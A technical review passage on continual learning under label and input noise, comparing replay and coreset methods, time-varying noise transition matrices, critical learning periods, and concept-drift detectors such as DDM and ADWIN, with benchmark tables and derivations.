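Karim and colleagues used Kim and colleagues' test, in which each CIFAR-10 task adds two new classes. Bang and colleagues also ran PuriDivER on it, so the table can compare all three methods. However, the methods use different amounts of storage.

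| | Symmetric 20% | Symmetric 40% | Symmetric 60% | Asymmetric 20% | Asymmetric 40% | Images stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 43.9 | 43.0 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 43.9 | 1,000 |
| PuriDivER | 61.2 | 60.9 | 56.0 | 62.4 | 46.4 | 1,000 |
| CNLL | 68.7 | 65.1 | 52.8 | 67.2 | 59.3 | 2,000 plus replay buffers |

A cleaner buffer explains little of CNLL's lead over SPR. At 20% symmetric noise, SPR reduced the noise by 75.5% and CNLL by 82.6%, leaving their buffers about 95% and 97% pure, but CNLL's accuracy was 25 points higher. Much of that difference probably comes from CNLL's use of the rejected images and its extra storage. Its working buffers hold 2,000 images, and its replay buffers have no fixed size.

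Extra storage helps other methods too, but it may not be enough for them to match SPR. When Kim and colleagues combined GDumb with standard noisy-label methods and doubled its buffer to 1,000 images, the best combination reached 33.1% at 20% symmetric noise and 24.0% at 60%, both well below SPR's scores.

### Selecting examples with similar gradients

Continual CRUST, from Mucllari and colleagues, assesses labels using gradients rather than the features or losses used by the methods so far. An example's gradient describes how it would change the network's parameters, and correctly labelled examples of a class tend to have similar gradients.

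The method looks for a *coreset*, a small subset that can stand in for the full data during training. If $g_i$ is the gradient for example $i$ in the full set $V$, the best coreset of at most $k$ examples is

$$S^*=\arg\min_{S\subset V,\ |S|\le k}\ \sum_{i\in V}\ \min_{j\in S}\|g_i-g_j\|.$$

Every example should have a representative with a similar gradient. Finding the exact answer would take too long, so the method adds one example at a time, always the one that reduces the total distance most.

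Training on a new class has three stages:

1. Train the network on all the data for the new class, together with the coresets of the old classes.
2. Calculate the gradients for the new data, using only the network's last layer to save time, and select a coreset.
3. Train on all the coresets, then repeat the selection with the updated network.

A variant called Continual CosineCRUST first groups examples by the direction of their gradients and discards small groups, on the assumption that these contain mostly mislabeled examples. It then selects examples from each remaining group in proportion to its size.

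The idea comes from one-off training. *Coresets for Robust Training of Neural Networks against Noisy Labels* (2020) usually kept half of the dataset and beat the strongest competing method by about 3% on average. Mucllari and colleagues keep only 60 to 300 examples per class, which is 1% to 6% of the data in CIFAR-10.

Each training label had a 50% chance of being replaced with a random one. The table gives final accuracy in per cent. MSTAR contains radar images of vehicles, and PathMNIST+ contains microscope images of tissue. Dark Experience Replay is an older replay method that also draws on earlier states of the network.

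| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | MSTAR | PathMNIST+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replay | 16 | 17 | 12 | 36 | 45 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 44 | 29 | 17 | 38 | 32 |
| Continual CRUST | 86 | 79 | 36 | 71 | 65 |
| Continual CosineCRUST | 90 | 73 | 40 | 73 | 65 |
| Joint training on all classes | 98 | 87 | 78 | 58 | 81 |

The coresets also reduced forgetting, which fell on CIFAR-10 from 87 points with random replay to about 21 with either version. But none of the competing methods was designed for noisy labels, so these results don't show whether selecting examples by their gradients works better than selecting them by losses or features. The method also needs all the data for a new class at once, so it doesn't suit a stream that the learner can see only once.

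Mucllari and colleagues also derive a guarantee for input noise, such as damage from a failing sensor. Suppose that a fraction $\delta$ of the inputs are degraded. The theorem says that training will eventually fit the coreset if the error $\epsilon$ in representing the full data's gradients satisfies

$$\epsilon\le O\!\left(\frac{\delta\,\alpha^2}{k\,\beta\,|\log\delta|}\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are noise-adjusted lower and upper limits on how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. The published formula has $\log\delta$, which is negative for $\delta < 1$, so it should presumably have $|\log\delta|$ instead. Mucllari and colleagues conclude that input noise does damage more gradually than label noise.

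The guarantee covers only how well the network fits the coreset, and a network can fit its training examples and still do badly on new ones. The derivation also assumes that the gradients for a degraded image equal the gradients for the clean image plus those for the noise alone. This assumption holds for some simple models but not for neural networks in general.

### Weighting labels instead of removing them

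CNLDD, the method that Luo and colleagues base on their error bound, selects buffer examples to cover the data well rather than to keep the buffer clean. It deals with wrong labels by changing how much each example counts in training.

Coverage depends on the *covering radius*, the largest distance from any example in the data to the nearest selected one. To keep it small, the method starts with a random example and repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already selected. The resulting radius is at most twice the smallest possible. CNLDD first selects 20 to 30% of each new batch this way, then selects the new buffer from those examples and the old buffer.

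This rule ignores labels and favours unusual inputs, so it does not exclude errors. CNLDD therefore has to estimate the noise transition matrix, the table of how often each class receives each label. It assumes that every example belongs to the same true class as its two nearest neighbours, so it can estimate the noise from disagreements between their labels.

Suppose there are two classes and each label is wrong with probability $e$. Two neighbours have the same label if both labels are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $(1-e)^2+e^2$. If 68% of neighbouring pairs agree, $e$ is 20%, provided most labels are correct. With more classes, the method finds the matrix that best fits the frequencies of single labels, pairs and triples. It estimates separate matrices for different parts of the data, since some pictures are harder to label than others. The matrices determine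 the weight of each label in training.

CNLDD also weights old examples by their similarity to the new data. It divides the buffer into a few clusters and estimates how much a simple classifier's performance could differ between each cluster and the newest batch. Clusters with larger differences get less weight when the network learns the new data.

Luo and colleagues removed this weighting in tests with 40% instance-dependent noise. Accuracy fell by 10.8 points on Digits and 6.0 on PACS, where the image style changes abruptly, but by only 1.4 on Yearbook and 0.9 on satellite images, which change gradually. Replacing the coverage rule with reservoir sampling lowered accuracy by between 2.3 and 6.3 points. The coverage rule therefore seems to help even though it ignores labels, as long as the training gives suspect labels less weight.

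### Which method does best?

Luo and colleagues ran most of these methods in one setup, with the same image alterations during training. They used five streams: PACS, Digits in two orders, Yearbook and the satellite images. The table shows their accuracy figures in per cent, averaged over the five streams.

| | Clean labels | 40% symmetric | 40% instance-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNLDD | 88.2 | 64.8 | 61.6 |
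| Co-teaching with random replay | 80.6 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| Continual CRUST | 86.4 | 46.3 | 52.0 |
| PuriDivER | 77.7 | 47.5 | 48.0 |
| CNLL | 73.0 | 57.0 | 47.0 |
| Random replay | 79.4 | 44.0 | 45.0 |
| SPR | 64.2 | 47.1 | 44.1 |

CNLDD had the highest average in every column. The ranking of the other methods depends on the type of noise. CNLL scored about 11 points higher than Continual CRUST with symmetric noise but 5 points lower with instance-dependent noise. SPR scored 15 points lower than random replay when the labels were clean, and no better than random replay with instance-dependent noise.

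In Luo and colleagues' experiments, Co-teaching, a general noisy-label method from 2018, did better than most of the methods designed for continual learning. It had barely improved on ordinary training in Bang and colleagues' experiments. It may have done better in Luo and colleagues' because their streams keep supplying new examples of every class, so the network doesn't depend on the buffer alone for any of them. Co-teaching was still unreliable, doing worse than random replay on the satellite images under both kinds of noise.

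The size of CNLDD's lead is uncertain, partly because Luo and colleagues designed the method and adjusted its settings for each dataset. They also report each method's best test accuracy from the last five time steps, which makes every score somewhat higher than a deployed system would likely reach. The streams change in style but never add classes, whereas SPR and CNLL come from work on learning new classes.

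For online streams that add classes, the best recent evidence favours the 2025 method from *Prototypes as Anchors*, which beat CNLL both with and without unknown classes. *EARL*, from 2026, applies when the learner can make several passes over each task. Neither CNLDD's tests nor Chen's included either method, so no current ranking covers all of these methods.

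## What happens when the noise level changes during training?

Nearly all the experiments described so far keep the noise rate constant within a run. In a real stream, the share of wrong labels and the quality of the images both vary over time. A *noise schedule* is how the noise rate or strength changes during training.

### Why noise levels change

People label less carefully at the end of a long shift, and new annotators improve with practice. A lens collects dust over months, while fog or snow may degrade images for only a few days. A company can also change the noise rate overnight by switching to a cheaper labelling firm or adding a new source of images.

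*Learning from Time Series under Temporal Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Gerych and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of label noise in health research. People report their own drinking more accurately in some seasons than in others. Participants in wearable-device studies misremember what they were doing, and some who are paid for labels enter them at random. Clinicians' notes, a common source of labels for hospital prediction models, may contain more errors when the ward is busy or a patient is getting worse.

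Four simple schedules cover most of these cases. In the invented formulas below, $\eta(t)$ is the noise rate and $t$ runs from 0 at the start of the stream to 1 at the end.

| Schedule | Example | Possible formula |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Annotators tire, or a sensor ages | $\eta(t)=0.05+0.35\,t$ |
| Falling | New annotators learn the job | $\eta(t)=0.40\,(1-t)$ |
| Periodic | Labels get worse every night or every winter | $\eta(t)=0.20+0.15\sin(20\pi t)$ |
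| Sudden | The company changes its labelling firm halfway | $\eta(t)=0.05$, then $0.40$ from $t=0.5$ |

Classes can also follow different schedules. Annotators might get better at telling trucks from cars while growing careless about bicycles.

### Why fixed settings fail

Suppose an engineer expects 20% of labels to be wrong and sets a filter to keep the 80 lowest-loss examples in every 100. Even if every correctly labeled example has a lower loss than every mislabeled one, the filter fails when the noise rate changes.

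| Actual noise rate | Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Correct labels discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 0 | 15 |
| 20% | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 60% | 40 | 40 | 0 |

At 40% noise, a quarter of the labels the filter keeps are wrong. Setting the filter to the average noise level doesn't help much. If the noise alternates between 0% and 40%, the average is 20%, but with a filter that discards 20% of examples, one in eight of the labels kept is still wrong, and the filter discards 20 correctly labeled examples in every 100 during the clean periods.

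A stricter cut-off leaves a margin for error. *EARL* admits only a quarter of each batch to its buffer, so with perfect ranking the buffer would receive only correct labels until more than three quarters of the batch was mislabelled. At 5% noise, though, the same rule would discard 70 correctly labelled examples out of every 100 it received. A learner filling a small buffer from a long stream can usually tolerate that loss, though less easily for a class that rarely appears.

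The buffer's noise rate also lags behind the stream's. With reservoir sampling, the expected noise rate in the buffer is the average over all the data seen so far. If noise falls steadily from 40% to zero, about 20% of the stored labels are wrong at the end, when all the new ones are right. If noise rises steadily from zero to 40%, the buffer again ends at about 20%, which is now half the noise rate of the incoming data. The learner should rely more on the new data in the first case and more on the buffer in the second, which a fixed replay weight can't do. When each task brings new classes, the stored examples of each class keep the noise rate of the task that introduced it. If hydrants arrived in the worst month for labelling, the stored hydrant examples stay badly labelled however good the later labels are.

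Some loss functions can resist wrong labels without a filter, but they have settings of their own. *Generalised cross entropy* replaces the usual loss with

$$\ell=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the label and $q$ is a number between 0 and 1. The push that an example exerts on the network is then $p^q$ times its usual push. For a label that the network considers 1% likely, that factor is 0.63 at $q=0.1$ and 0.16 at $q=0.4$. A high $q$ therefore suits heavy noise, but it also slows the learning of correct labels that the network doesn't yet expect, such as the first hydrants.

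Shitara and Ochiai (2026), in *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise*, tested generalised cross entropy in one-off training on videos of 2,731 signs, with 0%, 10% or 20% of labels randomly changed. On the network they used for tuning, the best $q$ was 0.1 at 0% and 10% noise and 0.4 at 20%. When they used 0.4 on a second network, it did worse than the ordinary loss on validation data, so they went back to 0.1. Another loss, symmetric cross entropy, worked with one setting at every noise rate and on all three networks. At 20% noise on the first network, it reached 44.8% accuracy, compared with 46.2% for generalised cross entropy and 36.2% for the ordinary loss.

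When a stream's noise rate is unknown, a setting that works across noise levels is probably preferable, even if it lowers accuracy by a point or two. Results for the robust losses varied a good deal from run to run, though, with a standard deviation of about 4 points for each at 20% noise, compared with 0.4 for the ordinary loss.

### A noise matrix that depends on time

Instead of looking for a setting that survives every noise rate, a learner can try to estimate how the noise changes. Nagaraj and colleagues replace the fixed noise transition matrix with a function of time, $Q(t)$, whose entries are

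$$Q_{ij}(t)=P(\text{label at time } t \text{ is } j \mid \text{true class at time } t \text{ is } i).$$

Their model reads a recording up to time $t$ and predicts the true class. Multiplying that prediction by $Q(t)$ gives the probability of each label that an annotator might write down at that moment, and training compares these probabilities with the label actually given:

$$\text{loss}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell\big(\tilde y_t,\;Q(t)^{\top}h(x_{1:t})\big).$$

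Here $h(x_{1:t})$ is the model's prediction and $\tilde y_t$ is the given label.

Suppose the model is 90% sure that someone wearing a motion sensor is walking. Early in the recording, people label 10% of their walking as something else and 40% of their other activities as walking. The label "walking" should then appear with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85. Late in the recording, the two error rates are swapped, and the probability is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55. If the label is "not walking", the loss is 1.90 early on and 0.80 later. The "not walking" label therefore has less effect on the model late in the recording, when it is more likely to be wrong.

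Nagaraj and colleagues proved that, with the right $Q(t)$ and unlimited data, minimising this loss on noisy labels gives the same model as training on correct ones. The proof assumes that errors depend only on the true class and the time, so it does not cover recordings that are mislabelled because they are hard to interpret.

In practice nobody knows $Q(t)$. They propose three ways to estimate it from the noisy labels:

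- *TENOR* trains a small second network that takes the time as input and outputs the matrix. It learns together with the classifier, and nearby times get similar matrices.
- *VolMinTime* fits a separate matrix for every time step. It can follow sudden jumps but has many more numbers to estimate.
- *AnchorTime* finds the examples that a preliminary model is surest about at each time, assumes that their true class is known, and estimates the matrix from the label probabilities the model gives them.

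The first two need an extra rule because noisy labels alone don't determine the matrix. Labels and predictions could disagree because the labels are wrong or because the classes are hard to tell apart. The rule is to choose the smallest-volume matrix that can still account for the labels, which in effect attributes as much of the disagreement to noise as the data allow.

They tested the methods on artificial data and four real datasets, two of motion-sensor recordings (walking or not) and two of brain recordings (eyes open or closed, asleep or awake). They treated the original labels as correct and added the noise themselves. The table gives accuracy in per cent on one of the walking datasets, with 30% noise on average. VolMinNet, an existing method, assumes a constant matrix. "Mixed" noise rises in one class and falls in the other.

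| Noise schedule | No correction | VolMinNet | VolMinTime | TENOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 75.5 | 88.3 | 86.7 | 97.9 |
| Falling, straight line | 72.9 | 81.9 | 81.8 | 94.9 |
| Falling, exponential | 70.0 | 81.3 | 79.5 | 96.6 |
| Rising, S-shaped | 74.0 | 81.6 | 83.1 | 98.2 |
| Periodic | 76.0 | 86.5 | 85.3 | 98.3 |
| Mixed | 70.6 | 85.1 | 82.4 | 95.8 |

With mixed noise, TENOR beat the best constant-noise method by 8 to 11 points on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, the sleep recordings, it was only 0.1 points ahead.

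Much of TENOR's lead over VolMinNet is unrelated to changing noise. TENOR was already 9.6 points ahead when the noise was constant, and it led by 10.7 to 16.6 points under the changing schedules, so modelling the change may be worth roughly 1 to 7 points here. In the closest like-for-like comparison, VolMinTime, the time-dependent version of VolMinNet, did better than VolMinNet on only one of the five changing schedules. In a cleaner test, one version of the correction used the true noise rates at each moment and the other used the true rates averaged over time. The first did better throughout, so knowing how the noise changes is useful if the learner can get that information.

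Nagaraj and colleagues also tried TENOR on recordings from 60 people who had labelled their own activities. It estimated the most noise around the times when people fell asleep and woke up. That is plausible, but the recordings have no verified labels to check it against. Those times are also the hardest to classify, so the high estimates could reflect that difficulty rather than noise.

The model trains once, making up to 150 passes over stored time series, so none of these experiments tests continual learning. Because $t$ is a position within each recording, every recording supplies another label for the same $t$. A model learning from a camera would see each day only once, and would have to estimate that day's matrix from that day's few labels.

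A learner that corrects labels also changes the noise rate. *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation* (2021) therefore re-estimates the transition matrix at every update, again in one-off training. The labels got cleaner during training with 40% asymmetric noise, but with 80% symmetric noise they got noisier partway through. The estimates followed the general trend but somewhat overstated how clean the labels were.

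Work on data streams often simplifies the problem in other ways. *Online Multi-Label Classification under Noisy and Changing Label Distribution* (2024) lets the true labels drift but assumes the noise rates are known. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (2023) gives a mathematical guarantee without assuming anything about how conditions change, but it needs several sources of labels for the same data, and the guarantee applies only to two-class problems.

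### Does it matter when the noise comes?

Two streams can contain the same images and errors in a different order. The best evidence that order matters comes from one-off training on degraded images. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) imitated a childhood cataract by shrinking CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels across to 8 and enlarging them again, which destroys the fine detail. A network was trained on the blurred images for a while and then on sharp ones for another 160 passes.

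If the blur lasted longer than the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp images. In another experiment, the blur always lasted 40 passes but began at different times. It did the most damage when it began around pass 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or no damage when it began late.

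Other kinds of early damage did less harm than blur. Networks recovered from upside-down images and swapped class names, but replacing every image with static did cause lasting harm. Achille and colleagues explain that a network learns nothing about natural images from static, whereas it learns from blur that they have no fine structure. After a long period of blur, the middle layers, which the network normally relies on most, stayed underdeveloped even when training switched to sharp images.

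The recovery from swapped class names is weak evidence about how networks respond to label noise. If every truck is labeled a cat, the labels are still consistent, so the network can learn good features and later correct only its last layer. Random wrong labels follow no consistent rule that the network could learn.

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found a similar effect in networks simple enough to analyse with equations. Their networks had two parallel pathways, like two eyes. When they blocked one pathway early in training, the other learned all the features and kept them after the block ended. A block in the middle of training affected only the features the network had not yet learned, and a late block had almost no effect. Early blocks also had a larger effect in deeper networks.

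This suggests that the critical time depends on the feature as well as the network's age. A continual learner keeps encountering new classes, so a week of fog late in the stream might barely affect its recognition of trucks, which it had already learned, but still damage whatever it was learning for the first time that week. None of these studies tested this possibility.

The order of the training data can matter even when the data contain no added noise. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks on a random half of a dataset until the networks fitted it, and then on the whole dataset. They compared these "warm-started" networks with networks trained on the whole dataset from the beginning. The table shows accuracy in per cent for an 18-layer network trained with Adam, a common training algorithm. SVHN is a set of house-number photographs.

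| | Whole dataset from the start | Half first, then the whole |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| SVHN | 93.6 | 93.5 |

Both networks fitted their training data equally well, so the difference appeared only on new images. A few passes over the first half of the data were enough to cause it. When the data arrived in batches of 1,000 and the learner kept all earlier batches, the gap grew with each new batch.

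Ash and Adams noticed that unfamiliar examples push a warm-started network much harder than familiar ones. Their remedy is to shrink every parameter towards zero before each new round and add a little random noise:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\lambda\,\theta_{\text{old}}+\text{noise},\qquad 0<\lambda<1.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the shrinkage factor, not the replay weight. Shrinking makes the network less confident but mostly preserves its predictions, and it makes the gradients from old and new data more equal in size. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) settled on $\lambda = 0.4$, a drastic reduction. The learner in these experiments can repair any damage from shrinking by retraining on everything it has seen. A learner with a 500-image buffer can't, so its loss of old knowledge may outweigh the benefit of shrinking.

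Starting with poor conditions can also help. In *Internal Neural Noise Progression for Emergent Classification Robustness*, Arslan, Jang and Sinha (2024) added random noise to the signals inside a network during either the first or the second phase of training on ImageNet. Networks trained with noise first coped slightly better with degraded test images than those trained with noise second. In another experiment, on CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures, they also moved from blurred images to sharp ones, which also made the network more robust. They call the results preliminary and the effect of the noise order small.

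These findings are compatible with the cataract experiment. In Arslan and colleagues' experiment with blurred images, the first phase lasted only 15 passes, while Achille and colleagues saw severe damage after 40 to 60. Arslan and colleagues also tested on degraded images, which favour a network that relies less on fine detail. They added noise inside the network and left every label unchanged, so their results give no reason to train on badly labelled data first.

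### When corrupted images help

Corrupted images can improve a model if they are mixed with clean ones throughout training. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) varied the share of corrupted images in the CIFAR-10 training set from 0% to 100%. This was again one-off training, and the labels stayed correct. The corruptions were random variation in every pixel, "salt-and-pepper" noise that turns some pixels black or white, and blur, each at three strengths.

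Corrupting about 10% of the training images brought most of the benefit. With the strongest salt-and-pepper noise, a network trained only on clean images scored about 25% on a fully corrupted test set. Corrupting 10% to 20% of the training images raised that to about 91%, while accuracy on clean images stayed between 91% and 92%. With the strongest blur, accuracy on blurred images rose from about 20% to over 80%, but accuracy on clean images dropped by around 20% as the share of blurred training images grew.

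Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues describe the corrupted images as a *regulariser*, something that improves a network's performance on new data by stopping it from fitting its training data too closely. But performance may have improved simply because the test images had the same type and strength of corruption as the training images. A general regularising effect should also improve accuracy on clean images or on other types of corruption. Clean accuracy didn't improve, and they didn't report tests on other types.

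In this experiment, most images in every pass were sharp at the 10% level, so the network could learn fine detail and also learn to work without it. In the cataract experiment, all the early images were blurred. A week of fog on the camera is closer to the cataract experiment, even if it produces only 10% of the year's images. Replay might help by mixing sharp old images into the foggy week and some foggy images into later training.

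Wrong labels should do more harm than image noise. Labelling a sharp image of a truck "bicycle" teaches the network a mistake that no deployed system will ever need to reproduce, while a blurred truck labelled "truck" still teaches it the right answer. In Shitara and Ochiai's sign-language experiments, changing 10% of the labels lowered the scores from ordinary training by 5 to 8 points on two networks. As expected, that is more than the roughly one point lost on clean images with salt-and-pepper noise, though the datasets differ too much for an exact comparison.

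### Experiments in which the noise rate differs between tasks

Few continual-learning experiments vary the noise rate within a run. *May the Forgetting Be with You* follows the usual design, fixing the noise before each experiment so that every method faces the same conditions. *Reinforced Interactive Continual Learning via Real-time Noisy Human Feedback* (2025) tests rates from 20% to 50% in separate runs. *FlatManifold* (Hisada and Tanaka, 2026) lets a robot's surroundings change between sessions and reports results at 40% symmetric noise.

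Separate runs still hint at what changing noise might do. Wiest randomly changed 0%, 10% or 25% of CIFAR-100's training labels and compared standard EWC with the corrected version, which limits the influence of high-loss examples.

| Wrong labels | Standard EWC | Corrected EWC |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.2 | 59.8 |
| 10% | 51.3 | 56.4 |
| 25% | 27.7 | 53.2 |

Standard EWC lost 5 points at 10% noise and more than 28 at 25%. Because the loss grows faster than the noise, a few very noisy tasks could do more harm than the same number of errors spread evenly. If half the tasks had no errors and half had 25%, and noise affected each task as it did in the separate runs, standard EWC would average about 42%. Interpolating between the measured points gives roughly 47% for a constant 12.5% noise. The corrected version would score about 56% in both cases. These estimates are rough because the noisy tasks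 in a real sequence would also affect the clean ones.

In streams made from web images, such as WebVision's, the noise rate jumps as new classes arrive, whether or not the experimenters intended it. But an average score over all tasks can't separate the effect of those jumps from differences in class difficulty.

*Data-Efficient and Robust Task Selection for Meta-Learning* (2024) deliberately varies the label noise. For each class in each task, it picks a random number of examples, up to a limit, and swaps their labels with those of other classes. The same method would work for a continual stream, but meta-learning aims to train a model to learn new tasks quickly, not to retain old ones.

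Two continual-learning studies come closer to testing a change in noise level. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) studies labels whose meaning changes, and adds errors only to the few examples that teach the new meaning. As the noise in those examples rose from 0% to 30%, the score of a standard method that trains a small add-on to the network fell from 84.2 to 76.9. The score of the study's own method, which also receives a description of the new meaning, fell from 91.1 to 85.9. This second source of information about the labels apparently reduced the effect of the noisy period.

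Cao and colleagues tested the opposite case by putting wrong labels only in the first task. The network learned the later, clean tasks less well too, and maps of what it responded to suggest why. After a clean first task, it recognised animals mainly by their faces, whereas after a noisy one it responded to more scattered areas, often other body parts or the background. This resembles the lasting effect of early blur, although here the images were sharp.

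Their method, *ErrorEraser*, tries to remove such errors after the network has learned them:

1. While training on a task, model how the features of each class are distributed.
2. Pick out the examples that fit this distribution worst, as probable errors.
3. Briefly train the network to assign them to an extra, made-up class.
4. Delete the output for that class.

On CIFAR-10 at the highest noise setting tested, adding *ErrorEraser* to EWC raised accuracy on earlier tasks by about 9 points, to 78.3%, and cut forgetting to 3.4 points. Plain EWC scored below 78.3% even with clean labels, so part of the gain must come from something other than undoing label errors. On WebVision, the same addition raised accuracy from 50.7% to 51.3%. Like other filters, *ErrorEraser* may remove rare but correct examples.

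The noise rises after a clean start in one of these studies and falls in the other. They use different tasks, methods and scores, so comparing them can't show whether errors harm a continual learner more at the beginning of a stream or at the end.

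## How fast should a learner adapt when its data are both noisy and drifting?

When the noise level in its data changes, a learner has to keep adjusting how much weight it gives new labels. If the correct answers are changing too, it must also adjust how quickly it replaces its old ones. Faster adaptation reduces the lag behind real change but also makes the learner fit more of the errors in the data. This trade-off exists even for a learner with a single parameter, whose best speed can be calculated algebraically.

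### One number that wanders

Suppose a learner tracks one number, $\theta$, which moves at every step by a random amount $w_t$ with variance $q$. The learner never sees $\theta$ itself. It sees $y_t=\theta_t+v_t$, where $v_t$ is a random error with variance $r$, and it updates its estimate $m$ by

$$m_t=m_{t-1}+K\,(y_t-m_{t-1}).$$

The *gain* $K$ lies between 0 and 1. At $K=1$ the learner copies the latest observation, and near 0 it hardly moves. Its error, $e_t=\theta_t-m_t$, follows

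$$e_t=(1-K)(e_{t-1}+w_t)-K\,v_t .$$

If the moves and the observation errors are independent, the variance $P$ of the learner's error settles where $P=(1-K)^2(P+q)+K^2r$, which gives

$$P=\frac{(1-K)^2\,q+K^2\,r}{K(2-K)}.$$

The part with $q$ is the cost of lagging behind and shrinks as $K$ rises. The part with $r$ is the cost of following noise and grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best gain:

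$$K^2+\frac{q}{r}K-\frac{q}{r}=0 .$$

The best gain $K$ depends only on the ratio of the drift variance $q$ to the noise variance $r$, and is close to $\sqrt{q/r}$ when that ratio is small. With $q=0.01$, the best gain is about 0.095 if $r=1$ and about 0.049 if $r=4$, so quadrupling the noise variance roughly halves it. An observation loses half its influence in about 7 steps at the higher gain and about 14 at the lower one.

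Models with many parameters show a similar trade-off. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) studies gradient descent with a constant step size $\eta$ on a moving target. Up to a constant factor, the long-run squared error is at most

$$\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{\mu}+\Big(\frac{\Delta}{\mu\eta}\Big)^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $\Delta$ limits how far the target moves per step, and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves. The best $\eta$ is proportional to $(\Delta^2/\sigma^2)^{1/3}$, so quadrupling the noise variance lowers it by 37% instead of half. The difference arises because the bound also covers targets that keep moving in one direction, while random moves partly cancel. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) derives a bound with the same two terms, plus one for a bad starting point.

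### Mistaking noise for drift

The learner has to know the variances $q$ and $r$ to choose its gain, and its prediction errors grow when either one rises. The table shows the error variance $P$ after quadrupling one of these variances from a baseline of $q=0.01$, $r=1$ and $K=0.095$.

| What rose | Best response | No response | Opposite response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, to $r=4$ | 0.195 ($K=0.049$) | 0.245 | 0.418 ($K=0.181$) |
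| Drift, to $q=0.04$ | 0.181 ($K=0.181$) | 0.231 | 0.405 ($K=0.049$) |

Leaving the gain unchanged produces about a quarter more error than the best response. Adjusting it for the wrong cause more than doubles the error, so a learner that can't tell whether noise or drift is the cause does better to leave its gain unchanged. The agents in *Not all uncertainty is alike* that assumed a fixed noise level adjusted for the wrong cause.

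A learner can distinguish noise from drift by comparing observations at different time gaps. The difference between two observations $n$ steps apart has variance $nq+2r$, because drift accumulates over time while noise adds the same amount at any gap. At one step, the variance rises from 2.01 to 8.01 if the noise increases, but only to 2.04 if the drift does. At a hundred steps, it rises from 3 to 9 with more noise and to 6 with more drift. The learner can therefore detect extra noise almost at once but needs a long record to detect extra drift. This test also assumes that errors are independent, so consistent mislabelling can still look like drift.

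### Drift detectors

Another strategy is to adapt slowly by default and speed up, or start again, when a *drift detector* raises an alarm. Many detectors track the model's error rate, measured against incoming labels.

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) keeps the average error rate $p$ since the last alarm and its standard deviation, $s=\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ after $n$ examples. It remembers the values at which $p+s$ was lowest and raises an alarm when

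$$p+s>p_{\min}+3\,s_{\min}.$$

*Employing chunk size adaptation to overcome concept drift* (2021) explains that a model's error should fall as it learns, so a rise suggests that the data have changed.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent errors and compares its older and newer parts. If their averages differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part. So the window grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change.

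*Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) points out that DDM can become insensitive over long periods because it averages errors over all examples since the last drift. If the error rate doubled from 10% to 20% after 1,000 stable examples, DDM would need about 240 more to raise an alarm, compared with about 1,900 more after 100,000 stable examples.

Label noise distorts the error rate itself. With two classes, a true error rate $e$ and a share $\eta$ of labels flipped at random, the detector sees

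$$e(1-\eta)+(1-e)\eta .$$

| True error | Wrong labels | Error the detector sees |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 20% | 26% |
| 20% | 20% | 32% |
| 20% | 5% | 23% |

From the first row to the second, the labels get worse but the model stays the same, so an alarm would be false. From the second row to the third, the true error doubles, but the visible error rises by only 6 points, from a noisier baseline. A window of new labels would need to be about six times as long as with clean labels to show the change equally clearly. From the second row to the last, the labels improve while the model deteriorates, so the visible error falls and the detector misses the change.

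A false drift alarm is especially harmful when a drop in label quality causes it, because the learner then adapts faster, or discards its old model, just as its new data become less reliable.

### Do comparisons of detectors agree?

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) show in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* how much a drift detector's results depend on the model it monitors. On one artificial stream with gradual drift, they paired the same detectors with three learners: naive Bayes (a simple probability model), a decision tree that grows as data arrive, and a version of that tree that can replace outdated branches.

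| Learner | ADWIN: examples between false alarms | ADWIN: drifts missed | DDM: examples between false alarms | DDM: drifts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 9,728 | 40% | 238,456 | 70% |
| Growing tree | 6,846 | 20% | 1,408 | 40% |
| Adaptive tree | 4,365 | 30% | 23,130 | 80% |

In their main comparison, Iovine and colleagues tested ten drift detectors on 16 datasets, using the same kind of simple learner with every detector. ADWIN found the most drifts and was among the fastest, but it was prone to false alarms. DDM raised few false alarms and reacted slowly. With the growing tree, DDM raised false alarms about 170 times as often as with naive Bayes.

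Earlier work had described ADWIN as cautious. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) found that ADWIN had the shortest delays and the fewest false alarms for abrupt drift in artificial data without noise. In *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*, ADWIN and DDM both raised few false alarms on stable streams. EDDM reacted fastest but raised so many alarms that its precision was 0%. Different learners and definitions of a false alarm may explain much of the disagreement.

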